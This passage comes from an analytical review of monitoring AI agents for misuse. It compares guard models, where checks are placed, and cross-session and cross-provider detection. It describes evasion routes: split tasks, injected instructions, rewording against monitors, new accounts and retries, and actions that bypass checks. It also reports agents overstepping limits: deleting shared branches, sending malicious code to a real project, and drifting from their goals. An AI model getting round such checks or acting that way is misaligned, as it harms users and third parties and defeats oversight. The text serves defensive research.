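Early flags account for nearly all the missing interval credit on decomposition. The share of early flags depends on the threshold. For the results above, Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold for each monitor that earned the most interval credit on the test records while staying within the 10% limit.

A higher threshold can improve the timing of the first flag. Suppose a monitor gives the draft email at message 14 a score of 6 and the decision to send it at message 25 a score of 9. A threshold of 5 puts the first flag at message 14, which receives no credit, while a threshold of 8 moves it to message 25, which receives full credit. But an operator who has only harmless traffic to calibrate on can't tell which threshold will have this effect.

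The researchers therefore also fixed each threshold in advance, using a separate tenth of the harmless records. Over 500 random choices of that tenth, interval credit on decomposition fell by an average of about 0.12 with Gemma, while recall barely changed. On injection the loss was less than 0.01. One such choice gave these results for decomposition:

| Monitor | First flag in the window | Too early | Too late | Never flagged |
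|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract-and-evaluate | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Single action | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Action with history | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Intent | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

The action monitor drops below the single-action monitor and also scores lower on average over the 500 choices (0.260 against 0.327). With Qwen3.6, the action monitor kept a small lead in the one split reported in detail. On decomposition, the history clearly helps a monitor catch more attacks, but the evidence that it helps with timing depends on the threshold and the model.

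The gap between the intent and action monitors is also partly an artefact of the scoring. The intent monitor often flags the user's request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, which is one message too early to earn credit. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the intent monitor's scores on the agent's own messages, its best interval credit rose from 0.166 to 0.410, close to the action monitor's 0.433. In a real system, stopping at the user's request would have prevented the same harm. The injection results are a much stronger reason to judge actions than this gap is.

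### Whether an early flag is a mistake

The researchers read 21 of the flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, forging a document or searching for a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. The remaining one had no good reason behind it. Opening the window four messages sooner would raise the interval credit of the five monitors they checked by 0.14 to 0.27.

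Many companies would be glad to stop a run at the phishing draft. The user of a split task is the attacker, so an early flag interrupts no honest work, and the false-positive rate already covers interruptions to harmless runs. The low interval credit on decomposition therefore reflects whether the monitors can identify the moment harm begins more than how much harm they would let through.

That moment still matters in some deployments. A security trainer might ask for the same draft, and a reviewer who receives the flag at message 14 has less evidence to tell a trainer from a malicious user. With prompt injection, the user is honest, so a flag before the planted instruction arrives would stop legitimate work.

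It is easier to detect when a run turns harmful if the change is sudden. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding runs that are ordinary until one marked step, and counted a flag as on time only if it came at that step or up to three steps later. A language model that judged each step in context was on time in 89% of the harmful runs it caught, or about 85% of all harmful runs. This result is closer to those for injections than to those for split tasks, where preparation gradually becomes harmful.

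The results also show that recall can be misleading. A guardrail built from 847 fixed text patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of those flags were on time, about the same as flagging a random step. It also flagged 78% of clean runs. Most of its apparent successes were false alarms in runs that later turned harmful.

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a milder response to early signs than stopping the run. They marked the first visible sign of risk, the action that breaks the rules, and the last action at which intervening still prevents the harm. They then trained a monitor to let the agent continue before the first sign, ask for clarification once there is one, and stop the run when the agent is about to break the rules. Such a monitor might respond to the phishing draft with a question instead of a block.

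Asking the user makes sense when they are honest, as in drift or prompt injection. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can answer with another false explanation, as the attackers in the Talos logs did. Gu and colleagues trained two monitors. The larger one intervened in time in 78% of unsafe runs across five benchmarks, but it also interrupted about 25% of safe ones, well above the 10% that Pramod and colleagues allow.

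Their last preventable action is a better endpoint than X if the aim is to avoid damage. In the phishing example, that action would probably be sending the emails, long before message 68.

### Runs in which the agent refuses

A monitor that responds to conduct should not raise an alarm when the agent declines to do harm. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful decomposition records up to a chosen point and replaced the rest with a refusal. They made three versions of each record, with the refusal at E, at O or somewhere between. When the refusal comes at E, the agent never commits to anything harmful.

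With most of the models tested, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these refused runs, at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary harmless records. Almost all of the flags fell on the earlier preparation, which the refused run shares with the harmful one, rather than on the refusal itself. The researchers copied the scores for that shared part instead of running the monitor again, so this result is largely another measurement of early flags.

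The intent monitor flagged 82 to 99% of the same runs with nearly all the models, and usually scored the refusal message above 8 out of 10. When an agent declines because the requests look like fraud, it states that suspicion, and a monitor asked about the purpose of the conversation treats the statement as confirmation.

Whether these are false positives depends on what the flag is for. Blocking the run achieves nothing, because the agent has already stopped, and each flag takes reviewers' time. But the user did make a series of requests with a harmful aim and may try again with another account or model, so a provider deciding whether to investigate that user would want the flag. The intent monitor may be better suited to reviewing accounts than to interrupting agents, provided the requests come from the user and not from an injected instruction.

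### How far to trust the records and labels

Gemma wrote every agent message and simulated tool result in the decomposition records, and every continuation in the injection records. It could see the attack's goal while writing, so it sometimes acted on that goal before the user's requests had got that far. This could have made the harmful records easier to recognise. Pramod and colleagues tested this by rewriting 50 harmful records without showing Gemma the goal. The intent monitor's AUC over the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. The main ranking of the monitors by AUC also held when other models did the monitoring, so it doesn't depend on Gemma recognising its own writing. Neither check shows how the monitors would perform on real tool results, which are often longer and messier.

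The position of E is less certain. Claude Opus 5 chose it for the decomposition records without seeing the attack's stated goal, and found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful records. The researchers left those out of the timing results. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 records under the same instructions, it picked the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful in itself, which also determines whether a flag is early.

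The refusal test used an older set of labels. When the researchers relabelled the same 548 records, E stayed in place in only 212. It moved in 294, typically to a point three messages later, and disappeared in the other 42. If the new positions are right, many of the refused runs stop before the agent's first harmful commitment, and cutting the runs at the new position would probably produce even more early flags.

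Human labels would help, though they also involve judgement. *DreamGuard* (2026) had two people independently review the first hazardous step wherever a model had proposed it, and excluded unclear cases from its timing results. Felicia and colleagues' annotators agreed well on where a run turned harmful, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But those runs had been written to go wrong at one particular step, which makes them easier to label than a split task.

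The 10% limit on false positives is generous too, given how rare harmful runs are in real traffic. With a limit of 2%, the single-action, intent and action monitors had no usable threshold in five of their six tests with Gemma. Most of the monitors were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

### Attackers who respond to the monitor

No attacker in the main results tries to evade the monitor. In a small side experiment, Pramod and colleagues took 40 records of each type of attack, all already caught by a monitor, and gave Gemma up to five attempts to reword each one. Gemma got one decomposition record and no injection records past the action monitor at its 10% threshold.

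This attacker is weak because it could change how the agent described its actions but not the actions themselves. A user with a live agent can try different routes to the same goal and see which ones get through. The researchers contrast their result with SLEIGHT-Bench, whose 40 attacks come from agents that choose their own actions to avoid detection. At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten trials. A malicious user has less control than an agent that is itself attacking, so the success rate for live misuse could be anywhere between these two results.

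## Where a check is placed and what it can see

The monitors in that benchmark read written records of each run. A company that deploys a monitor has to choose where to attach it, for example before each tool call, before the agent's final reply, or in the underlying operating system. The position determines how much harm the monitor can still prevent, how long the user waits, and which actions reach the monitor.

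### Before each tool call

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to check each proposed tool call before it runs. The guard reads the user's request, the list of available tools, the run so far and the proposed call. It labels the call "safe" or "unsafe" and names the kind of risk.

Harmful runs are rare in real traffic, so the researchers generated their training data. A language model planned a task with exactly one unsafe step and wrote the whole run. The researchers kept everything before that step and had the model write two safe endings, one in which the agent declines the risky action and another in which it recognises the danger and continues the task safely. They also generated a separate, harmless run that used the same tools.

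Suppose an agent reads an invoice with a planted instruction to pay a new account. In the unsafe version, it pays the new account. In the safe versions, it either refuses or pays the account already on file. All three versions contain the planted instruction, so the guard can't tell them apart by detecting that instruction and has to examine the payment. The harmless run, an ordinary payment, keeps the guard from treating every payment as dangerous. This training addresses the error that made the intent monitor fail on prompt injection.

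After 3,000 examples the guard was too strict. It judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. A second stage, on 4,000 more examples, rewarded correct answers and gave extra weight to whichever class the guard was getting wrong more often. If Δ is accuracy on safe cases minus accuracy on unsafe ones, the rule in simplified form is

weight of a safe example = 1 + λ × max(−Δ, 0)

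weight of an unsafe example = 1 + λ × max(Δ, 0)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. At the starting accuracies Δ is −0.218, so a safe example gets a weight of 1 + 0.218λ and an unsafe one a weight of 1. Training ended with 78.4% accuracy on safe cases and 86.4% on unsafe ones.

Zheng and colleagues then attached the guard to a Qwen agent and ran two prompt-injection test suites, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

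| Test suite | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | Harmless tasks completed, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Mean | 23.2% | 5.3% | 81.5% | 78.7% |

Mean attack success fell by 77.3% in relative terms and mean task completion by 2.8 percentage points, but the results differed between the two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the guard stopped 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded, with no loss in task completion. On AgentDyn, which was built to test whether defences hold up in changing environments, it stopped 56% and lowered task completion by 6.6 points. A company whose work resembles AgentDyn should expect weaker protection and a larger drop in task completion than the averages suggest.

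The guard also did less well when the harmful request came from the user. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of such requests, it cut the agent's harm score from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. No other guard in the comparison had a clearly better balance. The training data may partly explain the weaker result, since about 63% of the generated pool concerned instructions planted in the agent's environment and only 2% concerned malicious users or jailbreaks. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful user intent raised accuracy on recorded actions of this kind by 8.3 points, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that version on a running agent.

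They also tested the guard on 100 complete runs that people had labelled. It caught 44 of the 50 harmful runs but flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones. Half of the safe runs contained an attack that the agent had not carried out, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Even so, a 24% false-positive rate is well above the 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues used.

Each check took about 0.6 seconds. AgentDojo tasks needed an average of 4.2 checks, so the guard added 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time. At the same speed, a task with 200 tool calls would take two minutes longer.

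### Before the final reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this accumulated delay as a reason to check only once. In its design, the agent works normally while a separate program copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results into a single record. When the agent has drafted its final reply, the guard reads the whole record and releases or blocks the reply.

A guard placed just before the reply can work with many agent products, because the common ones all let outside software intervene at that point, even though they differ in where else they allow it. The guard can also detect a pattern that no single call reveals. For example, an agent may read a private file early in a run and quote from it much later, though neither step looks wrong on its own.

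Liu and colleagues tested the guard on OpenClaw, a personal agent that works across a user's applications. They kept only cases in which blocking the final reply could still prevent the harm defined by the test.

| What made a reply unsafe | Unsafe replies, no guard | With AgentDoG 1.5 (4 billion parameters) | With Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reported a completed harmful financial action | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
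| It leaked hidden prompts or other internal information | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| It revealed private or dangerous content | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 |

The guard reduced unsafe replies in all three tests, but two of the tests were small, and Llama Guard did about as well in those. The comparison includes no figure for harmless replies that the guard withheld.

The financial test also shows the weakness of this position, because withholding a reply that announces a harmful payment improves the score but does not reverse a payment that has already gone through. For the third test, the researchers left out many of the original attacks because their harm came from earlier actions outside the conversation. The results therefore apply to harm contained in the reply, such as a leaked secret, and provide little evidence about deleted files or stolen data.

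Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guard can't undo such actions. They recommend adding permission rules, checks on selected tool calls, and human approval for the riskiest steps. Auto mode already works selectively, through its exemptions and two-stage classifier.

The single check also saves less time than it might, because the guard writes an analysis of several hundred tokens along with its judgement. It produces its first word in under a second, but based on the reported speeds and lengths, the larger version takes about 8 to 10 seconds to give a complete answer, roughly as long as 13 to 18 StepGuard checks. The two teams measured on their own systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a short task would finish sooner with a check on every call. The single check saves time on long tasks, but those tasks also give an agent more chances to do something irreversible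 before the check.

### What guard models recognise in a tool call

A well-placed guard must still recognise a bad call. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 multi-step runs. They took runs that agents had completed correctly, used a program to insert a fault at one step, and cut the run there, so the guard had to judge the faulty call before it took effect. The 12 kinds of fault range from planted instructions and leaked passwords to invented tool names and missing units.

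When asked only whether a run was safe, no model exceeded about 63% balanced accuracy, even with a list of the risks in its prompt. (Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on faulty and sound runs, so guessing scores 50%.) Most general models flagged far too many runs, and one small Qwen model flagged every sound run. The specialised guards with downloadable weights mostly flagged too few. Without the list, Llama Guard 3 passed 97.5% of sound runs but flagged fewer than a fifth of the faulty ones. It caught every leak of a user's personal information but only about 2% of the instructions planted in tool results.

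Some of these misses are excusable because seven of the 12 fault types are operational errors, such as a wrong argument or an outdated tool, which a guard trained to detect harmful content isn't designed to flag. Missing planted instructions is harder to excuse, because they can make an honest user's agent act against that user.

Accuracy improved for some models when they had to choose between "benign" and four named risk categories. Four Qwen3 models scored between 74% and 84% on this version, while no other model exceeded 60%. Chen and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that general models consistently outperform specialised guards. No specialised guard was tested on the version with the best scores, and the guards' scores overlapped with those of general models on the plain safe-or-unsafe question.

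A model's score on TraceSafe correlated strongly (0.79) with its ability to handle structured data and hardly at all (0.05) with its resistance to jailbreaks. The test's design explains some of this correlation, since tool calls consist largely of structured data and many of the inserted faults are small changes to that structure. The finding is still a good reason not to choose a guard for agents by its results on harmful chat messages. Accuracy was higher on runs with 15 or more steps than on runs with 5, perhaps because the fixed tool descriptions make up less of a long record.

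Guard models may detect more than their answers show. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared pairs of TraceSafe runs with identical messages and final calls. The runs differed only in the definition of the called tool, which was missing some information in the faulty run. Three guards gave the faulty run the more suspicious score no more often than chance.

The researchers then examined the guards' internal activity, the numbers a model computes between reading text and writing an answer. They measured the average difference between faulty and sound runs and used it to rank the runs in held-out pairs. At the best layer, the faulty run ranked higher in 94% of pairs. The same edit to a tool the agent never called had almost no effect, so the measure was not just detecting that an edit had been made.

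Jiao and Anderson built a detector called TACIT on this finding. An unmodified language model reads the record of a run, and a simple formula converts its internal activity into a probability that the run is unsafe:

s = σ(u · x + c)

Here x is the list of activity values at one layer, u and c are weights learned from labelled runs, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In the smaller version, which uses a model with 4 billion parameters, training changes only about 5,000 values.

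The researchers compared detectors by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts performance on safe and unsafe runs equally. Across six benchmarks, TACIT scored 80.7 in its simple form and 86.2 with a more elaborate formula, against 62.3 for the best existing guard, an earlier version of AgentDoG. But the researchers had trained TACIT on other runs from the same six benchmarks. When they left each benchmark out of the training data in turn, the elaborate version's lead shrank, with scores of 65.7 against 61.1, and its score on TraceSafe fell from 86.5 to 48.3. Most of the original advantage therefore came from training on the kinds of fault in the tests.

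Retraining the whole underlying model on the same data scored about 84, close to TACIT's 86.2, so the stronger argument for using internal activity is speed. TACIT writes no text and takes 40 milliseconds per run, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard. At that speed, it could check 200 tool calls in about 8 seconds, although Jiao and Anderson tested it only on recorded runs.

TACIT reads the activity of its own model, not that of the agent it monitors, so it can work with agents whose internals are private. However, its score depends only on what is in the record, so unrecorded actions can't affect it.

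### Which actions reach the check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures how much an agent can do without it reaching a check. An agent's tool call may start another program, which then opens files or connects to other computers by itself. The check may approve the original call but receive none of those later actions.

The amount that a check receives, and how much it can understand, depends on where it sits.

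| Position of the check | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | The full content of requests routed through it | Any action that takes another route |
| Inside the agent software | The tool, its arguments and often the session, for calls that the software dispatches | Actions that begin outside that dispatch |
| Operating system | Nearly all file, network and program activity | The user's request, the tool's identity and the content of the data |

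When an agent uploads a customer table, a gateway that handles the upload can read the request, including the file's contents and destination. The operating system records that a program opened a file and connected to an address, but not whether the file held customers' details or whether the user had asked for the upload. It also records the activity of unrelated programs, which someone has to separate from the agent's.

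Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and worked out which ones a check could cover from each position. A basic gateway covers one, a check inside the agent software covers five, and a check in the operating system could cover 13. Five routes bypass every position above the operating system. Combining a gateway with a check inside the agent software therefore gives more information about some calls but leaves those five routes open. Most of the products they surveyed are gateways or checks inside the agent software, and only one enforces rules in the operating system.

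The researchers then replayed the same 15 actions through real agent software and compared the check's own log with a record from a sensor in the operating system. They needed the sensor's record because a check can't log an action it never received. Before each run, they confirmed that the check would refuse a forbidden action, since a check that had failed to start would look the same as one that the agent had bypassed.

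With both a gateway and a check in the agent software, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. The control in the operating system checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. A control in that position could in theory cover much more, but this product monitors only certain kinds of event. By these counts, the two arrangements together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not run them together.

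These counts don't estimate how often a real agent would escape a check. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis. No language model chose the actions, so the test measures only what the software allows. Toyoda and colleagues also point out that "checked" means only that an action reached the check. The check's decision may still have been wrong.

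Coverage and accuracy multiply. If c is the share of harmful actions that reach a check and r is the check's recall on those actions, then

share of harmful actions caught = c × r

A check with 95% recall that receives half of the harmful actions catches 47.5% of them. In AgentDojo every action is a tool call that the guard can inspect, so StepGuard's results there apply to the case where the guard receives every harmful action (c = 1). When a deployed agent has shell access, some of its actions may not reach the guard. A trajectory-level check covers only the part of the trajectory it receives, and a more accurate guard model doesn't help with the rest unless a later message reveals what happened there.

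An operator can also close a route instead of monitoring it. In the guardscope tests, a rule that blocked outgoing connections by default stopped both network actions that had bypassed the gateway. Such a rule doesn't require judging intent, but it blocks legitimate tasks that need the connection, so someone has to decide which of those tasks to allow.

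## Objective-level and trajectory-level screening compared

Objective-level screening can't assess what the user leaves out of the request, and trajectory-level screening has a similar limit because some of the agent's actions may never reach it. Which weakness matters more depends largely on who caused the gap between the stated objective and the conduct.

| Case | Who caused the gap | Stated objective | What the actions showed | Check that could have caught it, and when |
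|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk-mail platform | User, with false claims | Clean a company's mailing list | Real messages to people on what looked like other companies' customer lists | A demand for sign-up records, before the first mailing |
| Denial-of-service tool | User, with a false purpose | Stress-test protection for home networks | Nearly 2,000 Android televisions under the user's control | Proof that the user controls the target, before the model hands over code |
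| 2025 espionage campaign | User, with a false role and split tasks | Defensive testing | Break-ins at organisations that had not agreed to them | Proof of each target's consent, before the first break-in |
| DeCompBench | User, by splitting | About six ordinary office requests | Changes to files and databases that together did the harm | A monitor that links the sessions, partway through |
| Trading simulation | Agent, through goal drift | Maximise profits, or minimise emissions | Money in stocks that served the other goal | A comparison of trades and holdings with the system prompt, within a few simulated quarters |
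| AISI's cyber test | Agent, through overreach | Retrieve a flag from a simulated network | Malicious code sent to a real software project | A block on targets outside the test, before the agent sent the code |
| Branch clean-up | Agent, through overreach | "Clean up old branches" | A command to delete branches on a shared server | A comparison with the user's authorisation, before the command ran |
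| Invoice with a planted instruction | Third party, through injection | Pay an invoice | A payment to an account the user never named | A comparison with the request and the account on file, before the payment |

The last column lists checks identified in hindsight, most of which nobody has tested on these cases. In the last four cases, the user stated the objective truthfully, so better vetting of the user would not have changed the outcome. In the first three, the earliest useful evidence was outside the run, in a company's records or a target's consent. DeCompBench differs from the other cases because each request is harmless by itself and each session contains only one piece of the harm.

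### The case for screening the objective

Checking an objective is cheap because the request is short and the check happens once. A monitor that follows the run has much more to read. As Pramod and colleagues point out, if a monitor rereads the whole conversation each time it scores a message, its reading cost grows roughly with the square of the run's length. For N messages of equal length, it reads the equivalent of

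1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1) / 2

messages. A run of 100 messages therefore costs 5,050 message-readings, compared with 100 for a monitor that reads each message once. The difference is usually smaller in practice, partly because many monitors score only the agent's messages, but having the monitor reason in writing adds to the cost again.

An early check also happens before any harm is done. The user with the denial-of-service tool already had working code when the first strong evidence of bad intent appeared. An early check could have required proof that the user controlled the target before the user had that code.

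Vetting an applicant is intrusive, but it happens once and affects only people who want extra access, whereas a trajectory monitor reads whatever the agent opens for every user. Vetting can also use evidence that doesn't appear in any conversation, such as an employer's confirmation, and it identifies someone the provider can hold responsible.

Approval covers a person rather than the particular actions that cause harm. A tester with a genuine client can attack somebody else the next day, and a thief who steals the tester's password gets the same access. Strict vetting can also shut out honest researchers who work alone and have no employer to vouch for them. Sun and colleagues accept that stronger identity checks somewhat reduce users' access and privacy.

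### The case for screening the trajectory

Only the trajectory shows what the agent did, so screeners can catch drift and prompt injection only there. The trajectory can also show that an operator lied about the objective. The operator who described attacks on camera services as a hacking contest still had to send the agent to live addresses, which would appear in the trajectory however the task was described.

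However, evidence from the trajectory may come too late. A check before each tool call can stop a bad action, but the meaning of an early action often depends on later ones. For example, an agent may draft a phishing email long before sending it, and a security trainer might want the same draft.

Many actions are harmful only if nobody has agreed to them, so a monitor needs information about the objective to distinguish a hired security tester from a thief. An honest user's request provides this information. For example, if the user asked the agent to pay a supplier, the monitor can detect that a payment to a stranger doesn't match the request.

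If the user lies, the same lie misleads both checks. An objective-level check approves a user who claims to be working for a client, and a trajectory-level check then treats the break-in as work the client agreed to. The monitors in Hu's experiment made this mistake, approving more unsafe actions after an unsupported claim of authorisation.

A provider can forbid some conduct outright, such as an agent inventing an identity to trick a stranger into running malware, because it is harmful under almost any description of the agent's task. Most security work is more ambiguous. For that work, a declaration that lists the permitted systems, as the Bugcrowd researcher's did, would help both objective-level and trajectory-level screening. A user who lied about having permission would have to name the victims before attacking them, and the provider could then ask for proof of their consent.

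### How many flags would be right

The action-judging monitor in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark caught 94.3% of split attacks while flagging up to 10% of harmless records. If an agent service handled 1,000,000 runs, 1,000 of them harmful, a monitor with those rates would catch 943 harmful runs and wrongly flag up to 99,900 harmless ones. At that upper limit, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

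In general, if p is the share of runs that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Lowering f has a large effect:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 943 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 943 | 9,990 | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 943 | 999 | 48.6% |

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 8,400 hours at the 10% rate but only 160 at the 0.1% rate.

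The last two rows use a recall of 94.3%, which is unlikely to hold under a much stricter threshold. Several of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had no usable threshold in most tests even at a limit of 2%. If recall fell to 50% at the 0.1% rate, there would be 500 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about a third of the flags would be correct.

The assumed share of harmful runs matters just as much. If only 100 of the million runs were harmful, fewer than 9% of flags would be correct, even with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 94.3%. A monitor's false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of harmful runs for half its flags to be correct.

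Filtering runs by stated objective first can make the same monitor more useful. Suppose that 10,000 of the million runs begin with a request for offensive security work, and that these include half of the harmful runs. At the original rates, the monitor would catch about 472 of those 500 harmful runs and wrongly flag 950 of the 9,500 harmless ones. About a third of its flags would then be correct, compared with one in a hundred when it screens all million runs.

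The real gain would probably be smaller, because honest security work looks more like an attack than office work does, so the monitor would make more mistakes on it. The provider would also need another way to watch the remaining 990,000 runs. The 500 harmful runs among them would include those of the attackers who best disguised or split their requests.

### Harm spread over several sessions

These figures assume that each harmful run contains enough evidence to judge it, but some harm leaves very little evidence in any one session. Brown and colleagues cite people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and interview answers, which honest applicants also request every day.

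*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* tests two ways to remember a user's past requests. The simpler one passes the most recent requests to a classifier. It works when a large part of the user's traffic is harmful, but when the harmful part is smaller, harmless requests push the harmful ones out of the recent set. The other method scores every request on arrival and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. A model then reads these together and labels the user as harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

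Suppose a user has made 400 requests, and one in every 20 was harmful. The last 30 requests would contain only one or two harmful ones, while a buffer of the 30 most suspicious requests could contain all 20 harmful ones if the scores ranked them highly.

With the buffer, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller guard model that the researchers had trained on this kind of attack. This suggests that recognising a pattern across requests takes more general ability than scoring a single request. Mixing in enough harmless requests still raised every classifier's false-positive rate considerably. The simulated users asked random mixtures of questions about hazardous subjects, so the results may not carry over to people with coherent projects or to agents that act through tools.

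### Harm spread over several accounts

The buffer works only if the provider can tell which requests come from the same user. Kothamasu and colleagues object that an attacker could evade it by using several accounts or several companies' models. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the problem of multiple accounts but argue that each new one costs money and takes effort, that providers could adopt identity checks like those banks use, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. They also point out that Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved in the 2025 espionage campaign, although Anthropic did not specify in its report how the group divided its activity among them.

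Sun and colleagues examined how much of the problem comes from not knowing who is behind each request. They gave a simulated defender perfect knowledge of what each request would contribute to an attack, then varied which requests the defender counted together.

| Requests the defender counts together | Attacks that succeed | Honest requests for the same functions that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Those from accounts it can link | 100% | 0% |
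| Those from all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Those whose answers reach the same person | 0% | 0% |

Even with perfect understanding of the requests, a defender that relied on linked accounts missed every attack by a user with new accounts. A defender that pooled all users blocked more than a fifth of the matching honest requests. Only the defender in the last row did well, but it had information that no provider has, because users combine the answers elsewhere.

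Retries made defence even harder. In a test that favoured the defences, one of them held attack success to 8.75% when the attacker had one attempt at each request, but success rose to 98.75% with a second attempt. An attacker learns from every block, while the provider cannot tell whether it has stopped an attacker or an honest user. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need to make it harder to create new identities and retry requests, or find evidence beyond the requests themselves.

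The paper's proof covers anything a provider can work out from the requests, but the paper acknowledges that trustworthy records of what tools did could add new information. An agent's trajectory may contain such evidence.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, by Brown and colleagues, describes a monitor that looks for similarities between agent sessions across accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 85.0% of attacks while wrongly flagging 4.3% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor had to flag 9.0% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks. The new monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests, because it sent only a few to a slower model for comparison.

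Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. It also helped catch people who were not splitting tasks, because they reused variants of the same attack under different user names.

The monitor performed worse as harmless traffic grew. With only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it reached a similar recall at a false-positive rate of about 3% or less. In the example of a million runs, with 999 harmless runs for each harmful one, a false-positive rate of 4.3% would produce about 43,000 false flags. A provider could use these flags to choose accounts for closer examination, but could not reasonably ban people because of them.

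No monitor can compare sessions that another company holds. In the same study, a downloadable model solved none of a set of hard hacking tasks by itself, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it planned the work and delegated pieces to GPT-5.2. A user can run such a planner privately, so the company providing GPT-5.2 might have only the delegated pieces, and the only record of the whole aim may be on the user's own computer.

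### Sharing signals between providers

Companies could recover some of this lost evidence by telling each other what they find. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI and Anthropic helped found, signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects: weaknesses in models, threats such as suspected attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and the forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it. The update gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how many attacks the exchange has prevented.

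Companies can all benefit from sharing a jailbreak, and they can do so without identifying any users. To connect the pieces of a task split across companies, they would need to share information such as payment details or network addresses, even for users no company suspects yet. Sharing only the identifiers of banned accounts would be less intrusive and would catch repeat offenders, but it would miss a user whose pieces looked harmless to every company, because none would have banned that user.

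A fragment of a split task is at most an early warning. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that voluntary channels suit such warnings better than mandatory reports, because overly broad reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing them. But voluntary sharing depends on what companies' lawyers will allow. An article in Just Security argues that US antitrust law is too unclear for lawyers to let researchers contact rival companies directly about security. A policy brief from the think tank FDD (2026) warns that companies could face prosecution for sharing large amounts of user data, even to stop others from copying their models.

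In July 2025, the US government proposed a centre for exchanging warnings about AI threats. In February 2026, an official did not know when it would be complete, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The White House announced a different group in July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) says this group deals with software vulnerabilities that AI systems identify. Its work would help defenders repair their systems but would not link a suspicious user's accounts.

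Companies also share information about attackers they have already caught. Anthropic says it passed intelligence from the operations in its September 2026 report to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. This can help another provider recognise the same group, but only after the first has found enough evidence to act.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

A stateful defence has to keep records about people who have done nothing wrong, since no one can tell in advance whose requests will later form a pattern. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". With agents, the records can also contain other people's emails, customer files and passwords. The longer a provider keeps the records, the more a thief could steal and the more easily the provider could use them for something else.

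One way to protect privacy is to store fewer requests. The 30-request buffer is much smaller than a full history, but it keeps the requests that look worst and drops the harmless ones that might explain them. For example, it could keep a novelist's questions about poisons but drop the questions about plot. Keeping a little of the surrounding conversation would make the record fairer but less private.

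Providers can also have software make the comparison and let staff read records only after the software flags them. This keeps staff from reading most users' records. But misuse is rare, so most of the people whose records they do read will still be innocent.

Deleting records sooner would reduce the damage from a leak, but an attacker who waited long enough between steps could then escape the monitor. Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials as a possible defence. These could prove that a person has only one account without revealing who the person is. They would help a provider group requests by person, but the provider would still have to keep the requests.

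Long retention is easiest to justify when users receive something in return and the possible harm is severe. Anthropic's cyber verification programme comes close to this, since members generally have to accept data retention to get broader access. The case is weaker for someone who only wants an agent to sort email.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A company can also restrict what an agent can do, whatever its purpose, by giving it only the files, tools and network connections the task needs and requiring approval for irreversible actions. These limits don't depend on an honest statement of intent or a record of the user's past behavior.

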